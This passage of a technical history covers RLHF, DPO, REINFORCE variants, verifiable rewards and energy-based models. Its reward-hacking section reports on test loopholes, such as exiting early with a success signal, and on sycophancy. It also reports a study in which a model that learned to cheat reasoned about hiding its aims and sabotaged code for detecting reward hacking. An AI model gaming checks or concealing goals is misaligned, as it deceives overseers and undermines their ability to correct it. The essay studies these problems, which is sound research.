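Early RLHF projects on language maximised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. PPO also trains a network called a critic to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reinforcement-learning stage and trains the model directly on the comparisons.

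### From video games to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The system learned most of the tasks from between thirty minutes and five hours of this feedback, and the contractors saw less than 1% of what it did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward formula.

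OpenAI then applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million weights, and collected 5,000 judgements of which of four continuations best fitted a requested style. People preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. For cheerful text, they also preferred it 77% of the time to text from a model rewarded using an existing sentiment classifier.

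Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. This may be because they were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

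In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took much more care over the labelling. They trained their labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and raised their agreement with the researchers to 77% on two-way comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

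The same experiments help explain Google's disappointing results with BLEU in 2016. People preferred summaries from a model trained on the learned reward to those from a model trained on ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries. Earlier reinforcement learning on text therefore struggled at least partly because the reward was poor.

By 2022 the procedure had settled into three stages, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its outputs to train a reward model. Finally, PPO trained the model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even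 preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text (21% against 41%), but it did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. The "people" here were mostly the forty contractors and others hired in the same way, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group.

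### What researchers had expected

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Many alignment researchers agreed. He had hoped to discuss the approach's deeper problems, such as people's inability to judge the work of a system smarter than they are, but few were interested in the flaws of a method they didn't expect to work at all.

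This account is one man's memory of conversations, written down after his project had succeeded, and such memories tend to exaggerate the opposition. The 2017 paper supports part of it, because its main selling point is how little human time the method needs. But the essay also says that Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried a version with language models in mid-2017 that "didn't look promising enough to scale up". They were using LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers soon replaced. Researchers in 2017 therefore had some reason to doubt that RLHF would work for text, though that doubt was outdated within two or three years.

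The Meta team behind Llama 2, a family of models released in 2023, admitted that many of its members had at first preferred training on written examples, and that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to researchers in natural language processing. They changed their minds after trying it. A model that imitates its annotators also learns from their poor answers and can't write much better than the best of them. But annotators can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could have written neither. Since the team was reporting against its own earlier preference, its account is better evidence than Christiano's recollection that a method's reputation influenced researchers.

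Doubts continued even after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and credited partly to RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that many companies questioned whether they needed the method, and that people often said "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", meaning training on example answers alone. Preference data could also cost from $100,000 to $1 million, which few academic or open-source groups could pay. Groups that could not afford RLHF had reason to hope it was unnecessary, so it is hard to tell how much of the doubt came from the method's reputation and how much from its cost.

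### The charge of "just style transfer"

The next criticism was that RLHF had only a trivial effect. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model. RLHF gained a reputation as "just style transfer".

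In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert replies that style is a large part of what people value in writing and can't be cleanly separated from content. He adds that RLHF done well also raises scores on widely used evaluations. But he concedes that in 2023 and 2024, many papers used preference training to push small models up automated chat leaderboards that favoured long answers. Some reported that a model with seven billion weights beat GPT-4, but hardly anyone went on to use these models. Alibaba's Qwen team found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

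The charge that RLHF mostly changes a model's tone fits the leaderboard papers, but it fits InstructGPT less well, because InstructGPT invented facts half as often. That comparison is with plain GPT-3, however, so some of the improvement may come from the example answers InstructGPT was also trained on, rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Christiano had worked on RLHF for the sake of safety, and its commercial success started an argument over whether he had sped up the dangers he worried about. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was his main opponent in the comments on his essay. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also saw little sign that anyone else would have done the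 work on RLHF. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline, and he discounted it because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano disputed nearly every step. He thought ChatGPT would have made much the same impression if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. He based this on comparisons he had seen of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, which showed a real but modest difference. In his view, people were reacting to a convenient chat window and to several years of progress they hadn't noticed. He also said someone would have built RLHF once it mattered commercially, and gave as an example John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded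 him that it was speeding up commercial AI.

Much of this depends on how far RLHF improves on imitation, for which there is some evidence. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a version that had learned only from example answers. That is more than a modest difference, but a preference between two answers doesn't show whether a product without RLHF would have failed. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which apparently had no RLHF and soon began abusing its users. But a commenter in the thread noted that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

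Research outside OpenAI supports Christiano's position. Ziegler and colleagues list several groups that had already used human feedback as a reward for translation or dialogue, and another that was learning a reward for summaries from human ratings at the same time as they were. The KL penalty came from earlier work on music and dialogue. However, many companies doubted RLHF even after ChatGPT was released, and would presumably have been slower to adopt it without that example. It seems very likely that somebody else would have built RLHF, but it is much less clear when.

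In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader further argued that doing the work was neutral at best if others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. Kitcher's model of divided labour doesn't capture this effect, because it considers whether a community finds the answer but not when. By the end of the discussion, Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at eight to sixteen weeks.

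### The return of plain REINFORCE

PPO became the standard algorithm for RLHF largely because the best-known early projects had used it. It is memory-intensive, since it can require four large networks to be loaded at once: the model in training, the starting model, the reward model and the critic. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Back to Basics* whether REINFORCE, which needs no critic, would perform as well.

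PPO's safeguards make sense when a policy starts out random and one noisy update can wreck it. A pretrained model fine-tuned on example answers puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are much steadier. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, PPO's limit on large updates took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

They also tested a variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each answer's baseline. Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The first answer's baseline is 0.37, so training makes that answer more likely, with a weight of 0.53. The second answer's reward equals its baseline, so it has no effect. The last two each get a weight of −0.27 and become less likely.

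The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 chose each method's output over a reference answer. Pythia and Llama are open models with about seven billion weights each.

| Method | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

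The huge gap in the last column is probably not a fair measure of PPO. The PPO model's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. Also, no human raters checked GPT-4's verdicts. Still, the results leave little doubt that REINFORCE can train a strong language model, though many researchers had thought it was too noisy.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute that belief to the weak or random starting models in older experiments, including those of Ranzato and colleagues. Julia Kreutzer, a member of Ahmadian's team, had defended reinforcement learning for translation in 2021. The team did not rerun REINFORCE from a weak start, so their explanation remains an inference, but it fits what both sides of the translation dispute had found.

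### Verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

In some tasks a program can replace the human judge, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Lambert and his colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in autumn 2024, while building a model called Tülu 3.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers famous with *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a model that reasons at length before it answers. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without example answers. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format. R1-Zero's share of problems solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest for school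 students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is closely related to RLOO. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek's researchers avoided a learned reward model for the reasoning tasks because they feared the policy would learn to exploit it.

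R1-Zero's starting model was good enough to earn rewards from the outset. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, sixteen attempts have about a 93% chance of including at least one success. R1's reinforcement learning also took fairly little compute compared with the pretraining it depended on. Lambert puts it at 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for the underlying model. He reports that by 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling up such training could take 10,000 to 100,000 hours.

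### New ability or sharper old ability

Soon afterwards, researchers returned to the old question of whether this kind of training teaches a model anything or makes it more likely to produce answers it could already give. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with verifiable rewards did much better at k = 1, but when k reached the dozens or hundreds, the pretrained models they had started from caught up and often overtook them.

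An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training concentrates probability on the kind of solution that works for the first problem, so the model then solves that problem 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

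This is close to the peakiness that Choshen and colleagues described in 2019. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a modern counterpart to the 2019 paper's constant-reward experiment, training a Qwen model built for mathematics with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The researchers think that training brought out a habit that Qwen already had and that happened to help, such as working through problems in computer code.

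The reply, like Kiegeland and Kreutzer's, came from a test on unfamiliar material. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen had probably seen many of the test problems in pretraining. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, correct rewards helped and random ones did not.

None of that settles whether training can go beyond what the starting model could do with enough attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. They report that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed however many times they sampled it. Their result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' if short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while long, varied training sometimes adds new ones. Lambert takes roughly this position. He thinks that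 light post-training (everything done after pretraining) draws out existing ability, but that this description fits the compute-heavy training of frontier models less and less well.

The criticism that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce is weaker than it was in 2019. The gain then was a fraction of a BLEU point, which was hardly worth having. But a model that solves a contest problem on the first attempt is far more useful than one that solves it somewhere in 256 attempts, especially when nobody can tell which attempt is correct. The criticism still matters to anyone who hopes that reinforcement learning will discover wholly new kinds of solution.

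### Reward hacking

As doubts about whether reinforcement learning works on language models faded, researchers began to worry instead about reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Christiano and colleagues had already seen this in 2017, when systems exploited weaknesses in the learned reward unless people kept supplying new comparisons. The copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries may have been a mild case.

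The weak point of RLHF is the human judge. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects related objections, including that larger RLHF models show more sycophancy, or insincere agreement with the user. The most serious objection is that the method rewards whatever wins a person's approval, which may include deceiving that person. Verifiable rewards remove the human judge, but tests can have loopholes too. For example, a program can end the test run early with a signal that means success, so that broken code appears to pass.

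MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat like this. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack tests, mainly by training it further on documents that described them. They then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they were open to such hacks, but did not train the model to do anything worse than cheat.

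The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on every test of misalignment the researchers ran. When they asked it about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a harmless answer. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF then made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

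The researchers deliberately made hacking likely by describing the hacks in advance and selecting vulnerable tasks, so the 12% figure doesn't show how often released models sabotage anything. But the experiment gives the new bad reputation a firmer basis than the old one had, because it used a modern model and a company's real training tasks.

They also found that stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. The researchers think pretraining had linked cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating makes it more like the sort of character who does forbidden things. If they are right, the harm comes partly from the reinforcement learning and partly from what the model had already read about cheats.

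## Energy-based models

In RLHF, the model that maximises the KL-penalised reward is an energy-based model, though early users of the penalty didn't need to know this. Energy-based models score whole outputs instead of predicting one token at a time. They are older than today's language models, but by the time RLHF arrived few people used them to generate text, because turning their scores into probabilities is extremely hard.

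### Energy and the partition function

An energy function E gives every possible output x a number, which is low for plausible outputs and high for implausible ones. The model's probabilities are

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x′)), summed over all possible outputs x′.

Z is the partition function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The terminology comes from physics, where low-energy states are more common. A sentence with energy 1 is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as a sentence with energy 3. Z cancels out of this ratio, but it is needed to compute the probability of either sentence.

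A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of twenty tokens. A computer that scored a billion billion sequences every second would need more than 10⁶⁸ years to add up all the scores.

Leaving Z out doesn't work either. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows why with a bell curve of width σ, whose energy is x²/2σ². The energy of every data point falls as σ grows, so fitting the curve without Z would widen it indefinitely. Including Z makes the best width finite because Z grows with σ.

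A next-token model avoids the problem by local normalisation, making the probabilities add up to 1 at each step. For twenty tokens, that takes twenty sums of 50,000 terms, or a million terms in all. The model is still technically energy-based. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to an energy for which Z is 1. However, a next-token model scores a sentence one token at a time instead of as a whole. A rule such as "this phrase must appear somewhere" is easy to write as an energy, but a next-token model has to choose its early words before the rest of the sentence exists.

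### Training by contrast

Training should lower the energy of real text relative to everything else. The gradient of the log-likelihood does this in two parts:

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) + average of ∇E(x′) over outputs x′ drawn from the model.

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the real example x and raises the energy of whatever the model currently produces. The formula no longer contains Z, but training now needs samples from the model, a requirement that *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) calls "a major obstacle" in practice.

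The usual way to get samples is to start with any sentence and change it repeatedly. In the Metropolis-Hastings method, a program proposes a change, such as a different word, and decides whether to accept it from the ratio of the new sentence's probability to the old one's. Z cancels in this ratio, which *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) gives as a main reason for using the method. If each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the program always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by 2 with probability e⁻², or about 0.14. After enough changes, sentences appear with frequencies that match their probabilities. But it is hard to tell how many changes are enough, and Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, warn that the process can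 be extremely slow.

Some image samplers follow the gradient of the energy, but *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) notes that they don't apply to discrete inputs such as text. Text GANs had faced the same problem.

Noise-contrastive estimation, published by Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen in 2010, avoids sampling from the model. It instead trains the energy function to distinguish real data from samples of a fixed distribution, called the noise. The choice of noise matters because a model learns little when the two are easy to tell apart, as with English text and random strings of words.

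### Boltzmann machines and the move to next-token prediction

The best-known early energy-based models were Boltzmann machines, which Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues developed in the 1980s from a network of John Hopfield's. Each unit xᵢ is either +1 or −1, and the energy is

E(x) = −Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ − Σ bᵢ xᵢ,

where the first sum covers every pair of connected units. A positive weight wᵢⱼ lowers the energy when two units agree. To sample, a program picks a unit and sets it to +1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2(Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ))), then repeats this with other units until the frequencies settle, which could take very long.

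The restricted Boltzmann machine made this faster by dividing the units into two groups and allowing connections only between them. As Dai and Du explain, the units in one group are then independent once the other group is fixed, so a program can update a whole group at once. In 2002 Hinton added a shortcut called contrastive divergence, which starts the sampler at real data and stops after a few steps. In the mid-2000s his group stacked restricted Boltzmann machines to give deep networks a good starting point for back-propagation.

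Neural networks were out of favor in these years. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun recalls how he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio tried to revive interest in them and rebranded them "deep learning". Their success made Boltzmann machines less useful, because by the early 2010s bigger datasets and graphics processors let researchers train deep networks by back-propagation alone.

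Next-token models had practical advantages for text. Researchers could train them on exact probabilities, generate a sentence in one pass, and measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts unseen text. The perplexity of an energy-based model depends on Z, so it has to be estimated. Energy-based models kept their reputation for difficulty. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) names energy-based modelling as a competing approach and adds that training such models "can be difficult".

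An experiment by Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) suggests another reason. Their data were random strings of thirty binary digits that all contained a certain pattern. They multiplied an ordinary next-token model by an energy term that could detect the pattern, then trained a second next-token model to imitate the product. With 500 training strings, the second model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the ordinary one. With 10,000 strings it did so about twice as often, and with 20,000 there was almost no difference.

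The energy term supplied knowledge that the ordinary model could also learn from more examples. This result comes from toy data, but if the same holds for real text, an energy function loses its main advantage when examples are plentiful, as they were for the developers of large language models, who had trillions of words.

### Adding an energy to a pretrained model

Around 2020, several groups stopped trying to build text models from energies alone. They kept a pretrained model and used an energy to correct it. If ρ(x) is the pretrained model's probability for a text x, the residual energy-based model is

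p(x) = ρ(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* trains the energy function by noise-contrastive estimation, using text from the pretrained model as the noise. The energy function therefore has to distinguish human text from fluent machine text, which is much harder and more useful than rejecting random words. Suppose it learns to do this perfectly and assigns a text x the probability D of being human. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, D / (1 − D) equals the probability of x under human writing divided by ρ(x), its probability under the pretrained model. Setting −E(x) to the logarithm of that ratio and multiplying exp(−E(x)) by ρ(x) recovers the human distribution exactly.

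This is close to a text GAN whose generator never changes. To generate text, the program draws many candidates from the pretrained model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E). It therefore has to generate many texts to produce one, and it can't produce anything the pretrained model never generates.

*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) tried to avoid using a second network. Adding the same constant to all of a model's token scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the researchers used this constant to represent an energy. They report less exposure bias and more coherent output on two language tasks and one vision task.

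Khalifa and colleagues used an energy-based model to control a collective property of a language model's output, for example making half of its texts mention a female character, while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. They showed that the best distribution is proportional to the original multiplied by exp(λφ(x)), where φ(x) is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not. If 10% of the original model's texts have the property and the target is half, λ must be log 9, because multiplying the 10% by 9 gives it the same weight as the other 90%.

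They then trained an ordinary next-token model to approximate this target. The training step comes from Parshakova and colleagues and is nearly the same as REINFORCE. The program samples a text and raises its probability in proportion to its target score divided by its sampling probability. The division stops common texts from getting extra weight just because they are sampled more often. The finished model generates text as quickly as any other next-token model.

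### The optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning

The RLHF objective leads to the same kind of distribution. For a single prompt, with the prompt left out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ],

where π is again the model in training and ρ the starting model. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

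The expression ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, so divide it by its total:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting π\* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π\*(y) ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from π to π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible model is therefore π\*, the normalised product of the starting distribution and exp(reward/β). It is a residual energy-based model whose energy is minus the reward divided by β.

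Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The unnormalised values are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Their sum, Z, is about 2.28, and dividing by Z gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. These give an objective of about 0.41. Always giving the better answer would score 0.195, slightly less than the 0.2 for leaving the model unchanged, because the penalty would cancel most of the reward. If β were 0.1, the better answer's new probability would be 0.9998.

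PPO never computes Z. It takes small steps towards higher penalised reward, and the formula describes the policy those steps would reach if the network could represent any distribution and training ran perfectly.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula gives a better account of RLHF than reinforcement learning does. Bayes's rule multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence, then normalises the result to give a posterior. Here the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence. In the example, the better answer starts at odds of 1 to 4, and the evidence multiplies those odds by 7.4 to give 1.85 to 1, a probability of 0.65.

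Korbak and colleagues begin their case against the reinforcement-learning frame by pointing out that, without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so it isn't reward hacking. They cite Choshen and colleagues' translation results among the evidence that it occurs in practice.

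They then compare two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning without the KL term degenerates, while Khalifa and colleagues' method, which minimises a different divergence and isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, gives results comparable to those of RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

The frame separates choosing the target from approximating it. This is useful in practice because a model that insults people may have had a bad target, or a good target and poor training, and these need different fixes. The frame also covers methods that don't change the weights, such as discarding unacceptable outputs and sampling again, which is another way to draw from a posterior.

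The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't follow that reinforcement learning is a poor frame for every purpose. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that one could argue only the best output matters in translation or summarisation, although they see benefits in keeping the full distribution. One could argue the same about a mathematics problem with one right answer. They also admit that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF experiments.

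Reinforcement learning has also been useful to its rival, distribution matching. The doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, then uses reinforcement-learning techniques to make the gradients of distribution matching less noisy.

### How DPO cancels the partition function

Computing π\* directly would require Z for every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the formula without it. Solving for the reward gives

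r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y. And the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of answers A and B, so log Z(x) drops out:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π\*(A|x) / ρ(A|x) ) − β log( π\*(B|x) / ρ(B|x) ).

In the earlier example, the log-ratio terms are 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) ≈ 0.59 for the better answer and 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) ≈ −0.41 for the worse one. Their difference is 1, the true gap between the rewards. The calculation uses only four probabilities and doesn't require a sum over possible answers.

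DPO replaces π\* with the model being trained and adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the probability of people's recorded choices. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. A pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the rejected answer's implied reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

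The researchers tested DPO on models with up to six billion weights. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. When they applied the same models to news articles, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

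The dialogue test is weaker evidence about PPO because its only PPO model was a public one that Rafailov and colleagues could not get to beat an untuned base model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) cites later work which found that DPO often generalises less well than training with a separate reward model.

### Energy-based reward models

Lochab and Zhang's method adds an energy function to the RLHF pipeline. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, with no indication of how certain that number is. They add a small network f(e, r), about 3% of the reward model's size. It takes the reward model's internal summary e of the prompt and answer, and a possible reward r, and scores how well r fits e. The probability of r given e is then exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e).

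This Z covers the values of a single number instead of 10⁹⁴ sentences. Lochab and Zhang still got unstable or poor results when they approximated it directly, so they used noise-contrastive estimation. The real examples are the reward model's scores, slightly blurred to allow for mistakes, and the noise is 768 other values scattered around each score. Before training, they discard the roughly 25% of preference pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the human label. To score a new answer, the program usually starts from the reward model's score and adjusts it with up to fifty steps of gradient ascent on f, which is possible because a reward, unlike a word, can change by a small amount.

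The table gives the percentage of answer pairs that each model ranked correctly on two benchmarks, RMB and RewardBench.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | With energy function |
|---|---|---|
| RMB, harmlessness | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| RewardBench, chat | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| RewardBench, safety | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 67.5 | 68.5 |

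Most scores improved, but the ordinary reward model had only 44 million weights. Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs, and on the RewardBench safety questions the model scored below that both with and without the energy function. Lochab and Zhang also ran their method on models of up to eight billion weights.

They then used the refined rewards in PPO, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. Their version reached higher scores than the ordinary reward model or a combination of several. Reward hacking also began later, though it eventually occurred with every method they tried.

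### Safety constraints as costs

LeCun wants systems to use energies when they act, not only during training. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a system with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores those predictions. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Some costs describe the task, and others are safety terms fixed by the designers, which LeCun has called guardrails in later talks. For example, a household robot might have a high cost for moving a knife quickly when someone is near. LeCun claims that this makes a system safe by design, because it can act only by minimising its costs.

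LeCun argues in *Learning Abstractions* that fine-tuning language models on common questions always leaves a long tail of prompts that training did not cover, where a model that seemed clever can suddenly fail. A cost function that the system computes before every action would at least apply in unfamiliar situations. He also thinks the search should be over abstract representations, which leave out unpredictable detail, rather than words or pixels. LeCun has a stake in the answer, since he is executive chairman of a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and says he is devoting all his efforts to systems that predict in this way.

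The evidence so far is more about whether such systems work than whether they are safe. Meta reported in 2025 that its world model V-JEPA 2 could plan simple robot arm movements by minimising the distance between a predicted state and a goal image, an objective that contained no safety terms.

For text, *Mix and Match* (2022) adds up scores from separate models, such as one for fluency and one for a desired attribute, and samples sentences with a low total. Adding a constraint requires no retraining. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a GPT-style network so that each layer moves the tokens across an energy landscape. They suggest that this could help with alignment, but their experiments cover arithmetic-like puzzles and small-scale language modelling. They also found that the versions guaranteed to move downhill in energy don't necessarily perform best.

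One difficulty is that a guardrail energy is traded off against the task energy, so it doesn't prohibit dangerous plans. Suppose a safe plan has a task energy of 10, and a dangerous plan has a task energy of 1 and a guardrail energy of 5. The system minimizes total energy, so it chooses the dangerous plan, at 6 against 10. Designers can raise the guardrail energy, but then a false alarm may stop the system from doing anything useful. Dai and Du, who are enthusiastic about combining energies, also say that success depends on the accuracy and relative scales of the component energies.

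Another difficulty is that somebody has to write or train a cost function that detects harm. A search for the lowest-cost plan is, in effect, also a search for plans whose harm the cost function misses or the world model fails to predict. This is reward hacking that occurs when the system acts rather than during training, and Lochab and Zhang's experiments give no reason to think that an energy function is immune to it. Abstract representations could make the problem worse if they leave out a detail that matters for safety.

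Finally, the search may fail. LeCun himself says that most interesting search problems are intractable, and a plan with only fairly low energy is not guaranteed to be safe. Being "safe by design" therefore depends on three components that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard.

### Revival or relabelling?

RLHF is better described as a method that people later noticed fitted an old energy-based formula than as a return to energy-based models. Its developers added the KL penalty to keep text sensible and the reward model reliable. In 2022, when the method was already popular, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the reason for the penalty was "not widely understood". Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, used the energy-based form to analyse models that other people had already trained by other means.

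Methods are often redescribed as energy-based models. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* cites one paper that describes a classifier as "secretly" an energy-based model and another that describes GANs the same way. Dai and Du extend the description to diffusion models, word embeddings and much of reinforcement learning. The description can suggest new combinations of methods, but because it fits nearly everything in machine learning, it can't explain why one method succeeded and another failed.

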